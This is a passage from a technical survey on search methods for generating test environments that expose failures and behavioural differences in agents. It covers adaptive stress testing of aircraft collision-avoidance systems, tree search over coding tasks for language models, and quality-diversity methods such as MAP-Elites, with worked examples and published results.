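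The same researchers built such a generator for written questions. They trained a model to predict a question's difficulty from its text, so that many language models would not have to answer every new question. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to write questions at a requested difficulty, rewarding it when the predicted difficulty matched the request. For each request, the model writes 64 questions, and the program keeps the one with predicted difficulty closest to the target.

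The average gap between requested and predicted difficulty was 0.12 on the training data and 0.15 on the test data, about a tenth of what it was without the reward and the selection step. But these figures do not measure how hard the questions were for real models. The generator could also have learned to exploit errors in the predictor.

In a further test, this time with real models, Truong and colleagues generated two banks of 1,000 questions in the style of AIR-Bench and gave them to 35 language models along with the original questions. For the eight models outside the calibration group, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with those estimated from the original ones. The generated questions therefore measured much the same trait, but eight models are too few to establish how closely.

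Generating tasks harder than any in the bank is more difficult because the predictor has no examples that hard. The tester would have to run capable agents on the new tasks to measure their difficulty, and a task that every agent fails may be impossible.

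## Monte Carlo tree search for failures and for differences between agents

Monte Carlo tree search builds new environments one event at a time, using the results of earlier runs to decide what should happen next, whereas an adaptive test can use only tasks that already exist. The method suits agents that act over many steps, where there are too many sequences of events to try them all. For example, ten possible events at each of 50 steps give 10⁵⁰ sequences.

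The search stores what it has tried as a tree. The root is the starting situation, each branch is a possible next event, such as another aircraft turning left, and each node stands for the sequence of events that leads to it. A complete path from the root to the end of the simulation specifies one environment ξ.

### How the tree grows

Each iteration of the search runs the agent once, in four stages:

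1. **Selection:** starting at the root, the search follows existing branches, choosing at each node by a rule called UCT.
2. **Expansion:** when it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node there.
3. **Random completion:** it draws the remaining events at random until the run ends. (Tree-search researchers call this stage alone a rollout.)
4. **Backing up:** it passes the total reward back along the path and updates the average for every branch it took.

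UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", chooses the branch u with the highest value of

Q(u) + c √(ln N / N(u))

Q(u) is the average return from runs that took branch u, N(u) is the number of those runs, and N is the number of runs through the node. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried branches, and the constant c sets its size.

Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1, c is 0.5, and 100 runs have passed through a node. Branch A averages 0.60 over 80 runs, and branch B averages 0.50 over 20. A scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B scores 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74, so the search takes B. If that run returns 0, B's average falls to 0.48 and its score to 0.71, so the next run takes A.

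These averages are unreliable unless the search takes the same branches repeatedly. If an event can be any rate of turn in a continuous range, every run could start a new branch. Progressive widening prevents this by adding a branch to a node only while the node has fewer than kN^α branches, where N is the number of runs that have passed through it. With k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the root has about 25 branches after 100 runs and about 320 after 2,000, an average of about six runs per branch.

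### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used tree search to look for the most probable sequence of events that makes a system fail. Probability matters because a search that ignores it can nearly always find some failure, such as a crash with an oncoming car that swerves into the lane too late for any driver to avoid.

A run that ends in failure earns

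Σ log p(uₜ) + R_E

and a run that does not earns

Σ log p(uₜ) − d

Here p(uₜ) is the probability of the event at step t according to a model of the surroundings. R_E is a fixed bonus of zero or more. The miss distance d measures how close the run came to failure.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the first term favours probable sequences. A collision that needs one swerve with probability 0.0001 has a log probability of −9.2. A collision that needs two slight turns, each with probability 0.05, scores higher because its log probability is −6.0. Before the search has found any failure, the miss distance guides it towards near misses.

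Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the likelihood of any other single failure. The search provides this limit only if it finds the most likely failure, and they warn that it can get stuck on a sequence that is only better than its neighbours. The method also needs accurate models of everyone else in the scene.

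### Random seeds as branches

To continue from a promising node, the search has to return the simulator to its state at that node. Lee and colleagues could not save that state because they were testing a compiled program whose memory was hidden, so they used random seeds as the branches. At each step, the search gives the simulator a seed, which the simulator uses to draw the next event. The simulator then outputs the event's probability, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred.

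Seeds make a run reproducible, so a list of seeds identifies a node, and the search can return to that node by restarting the simulator and replaying the list. Seeds drawn uniformly also produce events with their natural probabilities, so the random completion stage needs no additional mechanism.

The drawback is that neighbouring seeds produce unrelated events. Seed 41 may produce a gentle left turn and seed 42 a steep climb. When a seed nearly causes a collision, the search can keep that seed or draw another, but it cannot adjust the event slightly.

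### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Each encounter lasted up to 50 one-second steps. For encounters between two aircraft, a statistical model based on radar data supplied the starting positions. The seeds controlled the pilots' own manoeuvres, while the sensors and the pilots' responses to instructions were deterministic. Pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three.

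The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 iterations for each, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 iterations for each. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain Monte Carlo, which runs the simulator with random seeds and keeps the best result, found none within the computing time allowed. When the search found nothing, the researchers could not tell whether no near-collision was possible from that starting point or the search had missed one.

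In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction. In one of these, the pilot was then below the other aircraft and began to climb. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, so in some three-aircraft cases all three received conflicting messages, and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

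Other cases were less useful, such as those in which pilots first manoeuvred sharply against the instruction. The reward is higher for more probable failures, but from some starting points even the most probable failure is very unlikely.

### Searching for differences between two systems

Ordinary adaptive stress testing looks for failures in one system, whether or not another system would fail too. Lee and colleagues also developed differential adaptive stress testing, which looks for environments where one system fails and another does not. Of the tree-search methods here, it comes closest to searching directly for environments that distinguish between agents.

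The search runs two simulators side by side. They are identical except that one contains the system under test and the other contains a baseline for comparison. The total reward is

F₁ − F₂ + Σ (log p₁ + log p₂)

F₁ is R_E if the system under test fails and −d₁ otherwise. F₂ is the same quantity for the baseline, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the events in the two simulators. The four possible outcomes have the following scores if we leave out the probabilities.

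| | Baseline fails | Baseline avoids failure by d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **System under test fails** | 0 | R_E + d₂ |
| **System under test avoids failure by d₁** | −R_E − d₁ | d₂ − d₁ |

The bonus R_E has to be large. If it were 0, a run with a near-collision in the first simulator would score only 600 when the baseline kept the aircraft 600 feet apart, while a run with no near-collision and distances of 600 and 5,000 feet would score 4,400.

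Both simulators receive the same seeds, so the simulated pilots do the same things in both as long as the two systems behave identically. With separate seeds, one system might fail merely because its pilots flew more dangerously. If two identical copies of a system each failed in 1% of runs, they would appear to differ in about 2% of pairs with separate seeds, but never with shared seeds. Once two different systems give different instructions, the aircraft are in different positions, and the same seed may then produce different events.

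A simpler method is to search for failures of one system and replay them on the baseline. Because that search doesn't take the baseline into account, it may use up its runs on encounters where both systems fail.

The differential reward is related to expected information gain. Suppose a tester does not know which of two equally likely systems is flying. An encounter in which only one of them fails identifies the system and so provides 1 bit, while an encounter in which both fail provides 0 bits if the tester sees only the outcome. However, the reward depends only on differences in failure and miss distance. If one system climbs and the other descends, and both avoid a collision by the same distance, they would be easy to tell apart, but the encounter would score close to zero before the probability terms are included.

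A tester could also use the method with two simulated agents that have different goals, such as one that seeks the coin and one that goes right. Lee and colleagues compared only ACAS X and TCAS. They searched from 2,700 starting situations in each direction, ran 3,000 iterations per situation, and kept the ten best paths from each.

| | Only ACAS X fails | Only TCAS fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paths returned | 27,000 | 27,000 |
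| Paths with a near-collision | 28 | 39 |
| Starting situations they came from | 10 | 22 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because paths from the same start may be near-copies of one another. If both systems were equally easy to defeat, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about 5% of the time. Ordinary simulation provides stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer. In almost six million encounters, the same version had near-collisions about 20% less often than TCAS.

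The search was more useful for showing how the systems differ. ACAS X gives warnings later to avoid unnecessary ones. In some encounters with fast climbs or turns, this left too little time, while TCAS acted earlier and kept the aircraft apart. In other encounters, TCAS issued an instruction to cross the other aircraft's altitude and then reversed it too late. ACAS X handled these encounters by giving an earlier instruction or by not reversing it.

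Requiring the baseline to survive also removes many impossible tests, without the separate planner that AIProbe needs.

### Repeated and unavoidable failures

Like other searches for failures, tree search tends to repeat itself. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested software that turns a flight plan into a detailed path. Each branch of the tree added a waypoint and the wind there, and the software ran only after the plan was complete. A failure was a turn whose stated length didn't match its geometry.

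| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | First failure at run |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 |
| Real routes from a navigation database | 0 | None |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling distribution towards the most promising results. The tree search produced far more failures than the other methods but did not find its first one much sooner. It behaved much like random sampling for about 500 runs, then concentrated on what it had found. Many of the failures came from two successive waypoints in the same place, and some differed only slightly. The high count is therefore a result of how closely the search focused on known failures and doesn't measure how many faults the software has.

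In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used tree search to find failures in a simulation of two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. All 25 failures it returned were of the same type, in which a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped.

They then rewarded each new failure for differing from earlier ones, in proportion to its average distance from them. To measure the distance between two paths, their program divides each path into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment, and averages the distances between matching centres. With the same number of iterations, the search returned 15 failures of the original type, 4 in which a car braked too little for a pedestrian, and 6 in which one car came too close to the other.

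This approach reduces repetition but does not prevent it, since 15 of the 25 failures were still of the old type. The archives used in quality-diversity search enforce variety more strictly. The distance between paths also does not show whether two failures have the same cause.

To deal with unavoidable failures, Corso, Du and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken a set of formal safe-driving rules for more than a chosen fraction of the run. They tested this with one car, one pedestrian and a neural network in place of the search tree. The car was blameless in most collisions found with the original reward, but with the new reward it had broken the rules in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run.

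### Replacing the tree with a neural network

The network in that experiment controls the pedestrians and the sensor noise, and uses deep reinforcement learning to learn which actions lead to probable collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared this method with tree search in three scenes at a crossing. A reward closer to zero means a more probable collision.

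| Scene | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, network | Reward, tree search | Reward, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, close to the road | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, further back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The network found collisions that were more probable than those found by tree search in all three scenes, partly because tree search relied on random seeds. Every seed adds a little sensor noise, and the small penalties for this noise accumulate over 100 steps. One seed also controls both pedestrians, so the search could not change one person's behaviour while keeping the other's. The network's rewards were still better when the researchers recalculated the tree search's rewards without noise.

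The difference in computation is less clear. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues report that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search, but in the second scene it needed 43% as many. They multiplied the average for a single tree search by 100 to represent the steps needed for confidence in the result. Without that multiplication, tree search used about 6 times as many steps as the network in the first scene, about 2% as many in the second, and about 16 times as many in the third.

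The network also received the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrians, while tree search needed only the seeds. Tree search can therefore be used with a simulator that hides its state.

### Trees of programming tasks

Tree search can also choose between whole tasks. *Prism* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2025) uses it to map how well language models write code. Each node combines a difficulty level with one or more programming concepts, such as loops, recursion or sorting. With ten concepts and five levels, there are 5,115 possible nodes. The search expands a node by raising the difficulty or adding concepts from another node.

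At each node, GPT-4o-mini writes a programming challenge. The model under test then writes a solution and, separately, a set of tests for it. If the solution fails, the model can try again using the error messages. After repeated failures, a "fixer" sees the whole history and attempts a repair. In these experiments, the model under test also acted as the fixer.

The search has three phases:

1. **Mapping abilities:** the reward is b·w + p, where b is a base score for success, w is a weight that rises with difficulty, and p is a penalty for errors and extra attempts. The search moves towards harder tasks as long as the model succeeds.
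2. **Finding weaknesses:** the reward becomes λ(1 − r) + γn + βI, where r is the share of tests passed, n is the number of attempts, and I is 1 if the model needed the fixer. The weights λ, γ and β are chosen by the tester. The search now moves towards tasks where the model struggles.
3. **Examining failures:** the program writes several new challenges for each weak node, keeping the concepts and difficulty the same, to separate chance failures from consistent ones.

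Majdinasab and colleagues occasionally choose a branch at random, so that one unlucky answer does not steer the whole search. Their formula for this step contradicts their explanation. Under the printed formula, the search chooses a branch at random with probability 1 − ε and takes the best-scoring branch with probability ε. The text says that random choices are rare and become more common as ε rises. With ε = 0.1, the formula would make 90% of choices random, so the two probabilities have probably been swapped. Anyone reproducing the method should check the code.

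They tested five models from 2024, all far behind current ones, and averaged the results over three searches. The table gives the share of challenges each model solved.

| Difficulty | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 83% | 83% | 85% | 42% | 19% |
| Easy | 73% | 63% | 72% | 22% | 22% |
| Medium | 44% | 35% | 43% | 16% | 3% |
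| Hard | 33% | 21% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Very hard | 26% | 24% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

In the first phase, GPT-4o's tree grew to 150 nodes, while the smallest Llama model's tree stopped at about 50. GPT-4o was weakest at dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Llama 405B often had the right logic but made syntax errors or ignored the required format.

The search aimed each model's challenges at that model's own weaknesses, so the rows are not a fair ranking. Llama 405B's lead on hard tasks may partly reflect differences in the tasks each model faced. A model can also fail because it wrote a faulty test for a correct solution. The paper separately lists GPT-4o as having no failures on very easy or easy tasks, which does not match the table.

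*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches over individual questions whose answers a program can check with web searches or code. It keeps two trees, one for questions on new topics and one for small variations on earlier questions. Its UCT-style rule replaces the average return with the share of a node's new questions that the tested model got wrong. A language model then describes each group of similar failures, using nearby questions that the tested model answered correctly to show where the weakness stops.

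The 12 models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong across five starting benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures on the generated questions formed 11 groups, compared with 2 for its failures on the original benchmarks. The 11 groups contained about 150 failures in total and the 2 contained 228, so the extra groups did not come from having more failures. But for the five models checked, between 32% and 51% of failures did not fit any group. The average cost per test case was below $0.10 in every setting.

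### Replay with language-model agents

Each node in *Prism* and *ProbeLLM* is a finished test, so the search never has to return to the middle of a run. But a tester who wants to choose which email an agent receives next, or when a tool breaks, has to go back to that point in the run. *Task-Aware LLM Council with Adaptive Decision Pathways for Decision Support* (2026) notes that ordinary tree search needs an environment it can simulate and reset.

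Replaying the seeds is not enough if the agent's choices vary. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that a language model can respond differently to identical prompts, and that small variations can accumulate. If an agent has a 95% chance of repeating each action, it has a 36% chance of repeating its first 20 actions. The search would then often add results from different situations to the same node.

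One solution is to save the full state at each node, including the agent's message history, the files and databases it has changed, and any memory it keeps elsewhere. The search can then restore this state and let the agent continue without repeating its earlier actions. Another solution is to let a node represent only the events and average over several runs, which takes more computation.

Random variation is a particular problem for differential testing. Suppose two identical agents each have a 75% chance of succeeding at any task. They can make different choices even when they share the environment's seeds, so in about 19% of tasks the first agent would fail and the second succeed. A search through 1,000 tasks would find almost 190 apparent differences. If the tester ran each agent five times and counted only tasks where the first always failed and the second always succeeded, fewer than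 one task in 1,000 would qualify by chance. This takes ten runs per task and would miss smaller real differences.

Lee and colleagues also used 1,000 to 3,000 iterations for each starting situation, which is impractical for an agent that needs an hour per run. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) reports that language-model agents typically run 20 to 50 simulations when they use tree search to plan their own actions. With Lee and colleagues' settings, 50 iterations would be spread over about 14 branches at the root, with three or four runs each, so the search would be little better than random sampling.

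## Quality-diversity search

Tree search tends to return many versions of the same failure, and rewarding difference only partly prevents this. Quality-diversity search is stricter because it sorts environments into the cells of an archive by their features and keeps only the best one in each cell, so near-copies of one failure take up a single cell.

The best-known algorithm of this kind is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune presented in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). Roboticists mostly use it to find varied controllers, such as ones that make a robot walk in different ways. A tester instead keeps the agent fixed and varies the environment.

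### MAP-Elites step by step

The tester first chooses a score and one or more descriptors. A descriptor is a number that describes either the environment, such as how many enemies it contains, or what the agent did there, such as how often it jumped. Dividing each descriptor's range into intervals gives a grid of cells. The program places some random environments in the grid, then repeats four steps:

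1. Pick a stored environment at random, with every occupied cell equally likely.
2. Mutate it, which means making a small random change.
3. Run the agent in the new environment and calculate the score and descriptors.
4. Find the matching cell. Store the new environment if the cell is empty or the newcomer scores higher than the current occupant, and otherwise discard it.

Suppose an archive for the coin game has four cells, and the score is the share of ten rollouts in which the agent misses the coin. At the start, level A (coin in the right half, few enemies) scores 0.2 and level B (coin in the right half, many enemies) scores 0.5. Three updates might then go as follows:

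- The program picks A and widens a pit. The new level, C, belongs in the same cell and scores 0.4, so it replaces A.
- The program picks B and moves the coin to the left half. The new level, D, scores only 0.3, but its cell is empty, so the program stores it.
- The program picks C and adds enemies. The new level, E, belongs in B's cell and scores 0.4, so the program discards it.

| | Few enemies | Many enemies |
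|---|---|---|
| **Coin in the right half** | C, 0.4 | B, 0.5 |
| **Coin in the left half** | Empty | D, 0.3 |

A search that selected only for failures would probably have dropped level D, since level B causes more failures. But a later mutation could move D's coin onto a ledge, and the resulting level would help reveal the agent's goal.

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives the usual measures of success. Coverage is the share of cells that contain an environment, and here it rises from 50% to 75%. The QD-score is the sum of the scores in the filled cells, and it rises from 0.7 to 1.2. A QD-score is hard to interpret without the coverage, because 100 cells scoring 0.1 give the same total as 10 cells scoring 1. Full coverage may be impossible, since some combinations of descriptors cannot occur.

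Random sampling usually fills such a grid poorly. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) gives the example of a descriptor that measures the average distance between objects in a room. If a generator places many objects independently, the average is nearly always close to its expected value, so scenes with everything bunched together or spread far apart almost never appear.

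### Variants that learn where to search

MAP-Elites mutates environments in random directions, whereas CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) learns which directions help. It draws a batch of candidates from a multivariate normal distribution, ranks them, and then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the best ones. On its own, CMA-ES searches for a single optimum. Nikolaidis and his collaborators combined it with an archive in two ways.

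CMA-ME ranks each candidate by how much it improves the archive, which is its score minus that of the cell's current occupant (or zero if the cell is empty). The search therefore favors cells that are empty or hold low-scoring environments, but it can leave a good region too soon. If a candidate scoring 99 replaces one scoring 0.3, the improvement is 98.7. If the next candidate scores 100 in the same cell, the improvement is only 1, so the search moves away from the best environment it has found.

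CMA-MAE replaces the occupant's score with a threshold, t, that rises gradually. The improvement is f(ξ) − t, where f(ξ) is the candidate's score, and the threshold then becomes

t ← (1 − α)t + αf(ξ)

Suppose five candidates in a row score 100 in the same cell, and t starts at 0. With α = 0.5, the improvements are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. CMA-ME would give 100 and then four zeros. Setting α to 0 turns the method into plain CMA-ES, and setting it to 1 turns it into CMA-ME.

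The gradual threshold also helps when many failures have the same score, for example when every failed run ends at a time limit. Once CMA-ME has filled the nearby cells with such failures, no candidate improves the archive, so the search has nothing to guide it. In CMA-MAE, less-visited cells have lower thresholds, so the search moves towards them. The main drawback of both variants is that their computation grows with the square of the number of parameters that describe an environment.

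### Mapping behaviour with a surrogate

The score and descriptors determine what a tester can learn from the archive. In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) wanted to see how varied an agent's behaviour could be, so they scored each maze 1 if it was solvable and 0 if it was not. They used the number of walls and the average length of the agent's path as descriptors. The resulting archive holds solvable mazes in which the agent takes a short path, takes a long path or fails to reach the goal.

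The agent's behaviour was partly random, so the researchers averaged 50 runs in each maze. Their program, DSAGE, reduces the number of mazes that need these runs. A surrogate model predicts which tiles the agent will visit, then uses that prediction to estimate the score and descriptors. The program runs a complete quality-diversity search on these estimates, takes one environment from each region of the resulting archive, and tests the real agent there. It retrains the surrogate on the results and repeats the process. Only environments the real agent has tried enter the final archive.

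MAP-Elites tested 100,000 mazes, and DSAGE reached the same QD-score with about 34,000. At 50 runs per maze, DSAGE still needed about 1.7 million runs. In a Super Mario game, DSAGE needed about 2,500 levels to reach a set QD-score, compared with about 5,800 for CMA-ME, which uses no surrogate. A simpler surrogate-based search, which did not predict tiles and simulated every environment in its archive, needed 10,000, so a badly designed surrogate can make a search less efficient than using none.

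Even the better surrogate's predictions of path length were off by 97 steps on average, on a scale that ends at 648. It was accurate enough to help choose which mazes to run, but not to replace the runs. The archive also showed that a maze's appearance can be a misleading guide to its difficulty, since the agent got stuck in one maze with very few walls but solved a cluttered one with several dead ends.

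### Mapping failures

If the score measures failure, the archive shows the agent's weaknesses. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) tested policies that land a spacecraft, walk over obstacles and drive a taxi. They gave tests a higher score when the agent's total reward was lower, because a pass or fail result does not show how close the agent came to failing.

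The researchers compared MAP-Elites with random testing, Novelty Search and MDPFuzz, giving each method 5,000 tests and repeating every experiment ten times. Novelty Search ignores the score and looks only for new behaviour, while MDPFuzz mutates tests that have led to unfamiliar sequences of states. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
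|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Spacecraft | up to +206% | up to +152% | About the same |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

A search that found more failures did not always find more kinds of failure. The researchers also counted how many cells of a 50-by-50 grid held at least one failure. On this measure, MAP-Elites and Novelty Search clearly beat random testing only for the spacecraft, by 189% and 138% respectively.

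Even the spacecraft result depends on the descriptors, which were the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. The final states of the failed landings were up to 30% closer together than in random testing. The researchers suggest that the craft touched down in many different ways and then hit the same edge of the landscape.

Researchers have also used quality-diversity search to find varied prompts that make language models respond unsafely.

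### Robot policies that take vision and language

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in three robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Their program, Q-DEG, keeps the instruction the same and uses CMA-MAE to vary 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera and the light, and the colours of the table and reflections.

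Some mutations produce scenes that no longer match the instruction. For example, if the robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate, a mutation may put the two far apart. An optimiser then makes the smallest change to the scene that brings them close together again. The program also subtracts the size of this repair from the feedback to CMA-ES, which steers the search away from invalid scenes.

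Each scene's score is the policy's failure rate over four rollouts, except that a scene scores zero if all four fail. Zhao and colleagues wanted scenes near the limit of the policy's ability, partly so that they could retrain it on its own successes. The rule removes impossible scenes but also some possible ones. A policy that succeeds 25% of the time in a scene will fail all four rollouts about 32% of the time, and a scene that the robot could handle but where this policy always fails will always score zero.

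Each search used 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 scenes. The researchers compared Q-DEG with random changes close to the default scene and with CMA-ES, which searched only for failures. They report that all three methods found hundreds of scenes with mixed results, although the random changes caused few failures in the two stronger policies. CMA-ES found about as many mixed-result scenes as Q-DEG overall, but they clustered around a few arrangements. Q-DEG found more than CMA-ES on the most robust policy, π0.5.

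Sampling uniformly from the whole permitted range gave an average of 0, 29 and 179 mixed-result scenes for the three policies, because the policies failed every rollout in most of the other scenes.

They kept a fifth of each method's mixed-result scenes for a separate test. The table shows how often the original policies succeeded there.

| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
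| Default | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Random changes | 29% | 56% | 77% |
| CMA-ES | 28% | 46% | 55% |
| Q-DEG | 55% | 47% | 38% |

Q-DEG's scenes were the hardest for π0.5 but the easiest of the altered scenes for π0-FAST, so its advantage in variety is more consistent than its advantage in difficulty. Retraining π0.5 on the successful rollouts from Q-DEG raised its success rate on held-out Q-DEG scenes from 38% to 82%. The same procedure raised π0-FAST's success rate by only about one percentage point.

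### Mapping differences between agents

Quality-diversity search can also use the difference between two agents' results as its score, as differential stress testing does. The archive then becomes a map of environments that distinguish the agents. An early example, *Exploring the Feature Space of TSP Instances Using Quality Diversity* (Bossek and Neumann, 2022), generates varied route-planning problems on which solvers perform differently.

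In *QD-MAPPER*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did the same for algorithms that steer many robots around a map without collisions. They generated 10,000 maps for each comparison, with the number and local pattern of obstacles as descriptors. To compare the planners EECBS and PBS, they used the difference in running time as the score.

Maps with obstacles on more than half of their squares were usually too hard for both planners, so they showed little difference between them. On the other maps, either planner could do better. On one map with long, wide corridors, EECBS solved 95.5% of 200 problems within the time limit and PBS solved 69.5%. On another map, EECBS solved 56.5% and PBS solved 96.5%. An earlier comparison had found EECBS better on five of six standard maps, which gave little sign of how much the result depends on the map.

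The same idea works when one agent is much stronger overall. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri et al., 2024) describes MADRID and uses it to look for weaknesses in TiZero, an AI football team trained for 45 days. Each environment sets the starting positions of the ball and 20 players, and a run lasts 128 steps or until a goal. The ball's position determines which of 160 cells on the pitch the environment belongs to.

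MADRID estimates regret, the gap between the best achievable return and TiZero's own. The best possible team is unknown, so the program uses 51 reference teams instead: 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple bots. Each has its own layer of the archive, which gives 8,160 cells in total. A goal for the first team counts as 1, a goal against it as −1 and no goal as 0. The score is

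(reference team's result against TiZero) − (TiZero's result against itself)

A high score means that the reference team did better from the same starting position, so a better result was possible.

TiZero was stronger than the reference teams in random positions, so random search found almost no regret. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID stored, a weaker team did better than TiZero. A version that kept the archive but generated every new position from scratch fell behind as the search went on, so mutating the stored positions helped.

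Videos of the highest-scoring positions showed TiZero passing to offside players, shooting into its own goal and failing to tackle slow-moving opponents. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days on one GPU and ten CPUs.

None of these systems compares two hypotheses about a single agent, but a small change would let them do so. In the coin game, the tester could score each level by its expected information gain, or by the difference between the success rates that the two hypotheses predict. For each combination of, say, coin position and number of enemies, the archive would then hold the level that best distinguishes the two hypotheses.

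Variety would be useful here because both hypotheses may be wrong. The real agent might look like a coin-seeker in some cells and like an agent that goes right in others, which would give the tester reason to doubt both but could not be seen in a single best level.

### Choosing descriptors

Quality-diversity search selects environments only by their descriptors and score, so it does not encourage variation in anything else. For example, an archive of coin levels sorted by pit width could reach 100% coverage with the coin in the same place in every level.

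The choice of descriptors also affects how many failures a search finds. Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of descriptors for the walking robot. MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more failures than random testing, depending on the pair. Novelty Search, which relies entirely on the descriptors, found from about 20% fewer to 90% more failures than random testing.

Testers can compare descriptors before running a long search. Qian and colleagues generated about 4,400 maps without favouring any planner, then ran PBS on them. The number of obstacles predicted PBS's running time better than a measure of congestion did. They also found that one measure of pattern regularity led to simple maps with one large open area, so they chose another.

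With learned descriptors, researchers don't have to guess which features matter. Q-DEG records the activity of the policy's last hidden layer at the start of each rollout and reduces these thousands of values to the two combinations that vary most across sample scenes. Two scenes fall into different cells if the network responds to them differently, regardless of how similar they look to a person.

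However, the two combinations retain only about half of the variation, and they reflect the opening scene rather than the robot's later behavior. The tester also needs access to the network's internal activity. A cell has no plain meaning such as "many enemies", and another policy's network would produce a different grid, so the tester cannot compare two agents cell by cell.

### Archives with many dimensions

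Adding descriptors quickly makes a grid too large to fill. Two descriptors with ten intervals each give 100 cells, and six give a million. Narrow intervals can also make a grid too large, even with only two descriptors. Q-DEG divides each of its two descriptors into 100 intervals, which gives 10,000 cells, but its 800 scenes could fill at most 8% of them.

A centroid-based archive fixes the number of cells in advance. It spreads that many centre points through the descriptor space and assigns each environment to the nearest one. Nikolaidis warns that the cells therefore get larger as descriptors are added, so new environments may all land in the same cell. With 1,000 cells, each cell spans roughly 3% of each descriptor's range if there are two descriptors and about 50% if there are ten. At the larger size, a small mutation will rarely move an environment to a different cell.

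Other archives have no cells. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) calls these unstructured. A typical one accepts an environment if its descriptors are far enough from those already stored, so the tester chooses a minimum distance instead of a number of cells. Nikolaidis and his collaborators have also tried estimating how densely the search has covered each region and steering it towards the sparse ones. This worked well with many descriptors, but only when they ignored the score and searched for diversity alone.

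### Lucky environments

MAP-Elites keeps the highest score it has seen in each cell, which causes trouble when scores are noisy. Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time in each of 200 environments that belong to the same cell, and the program runs it four times in each. There is about an 80% chance that the agent will fail all four rollouts in at least one of them. That environment then has a score of 1, and no later one can beat it, even one where the agent really fails 80% of the time. (Mazouni and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing all the randomness in their simulators.)

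The Q-DEG results show signs of the same effect. Every scene in the held-out tests had caused at least one failure in four rollouts, so the success rate during the search was at most 75% in each. In new rollouts, π0.5 succeeded 77% of the time in the scenes produced by random changes, so some of the original failures were probably bad luck. MADRID's scores, which average four repetitions, are likely to be somewhat too high for the same reason.

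More rollouts reduce the noise. For an agent that fails half the time, the standard error of the failure rate is 25 percentage points with four rollouts and 7 points with 50. Running 5,000 candidates 50 times each takes 250,000 rollouts, but running only the stored environments 50 more times takes 8,000 for an archive of 160 cells. Qian and colleagues ran each map five times during the search, then ran the maps they wanted to discuss 200 times.

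The tester should base the final estimate only on the new runs, because the program used the old ones to select the environment. Rerunning at the end cannot recover better environments that the program has discarded. To avoid discarding them, the program can rerun the occupant whenever a new environment competes with it, and average all the occupant's results. After 16 more rollouts, the lucky environment's score would fall from 1 to about 0.44, and a new environment where the agent fails 80% of the time would probably replace it.

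## Unsupervised environment design

Researchers developed unsupervised environment design to train agents, not to test them. A program called the teacher keeps choosing environments in which the learning agent, or student, still has room to improve. This requires a measure of how far the student falls short in each environment, and a tester could apply the same measure to a finished agent.

### Regret and impossible environments

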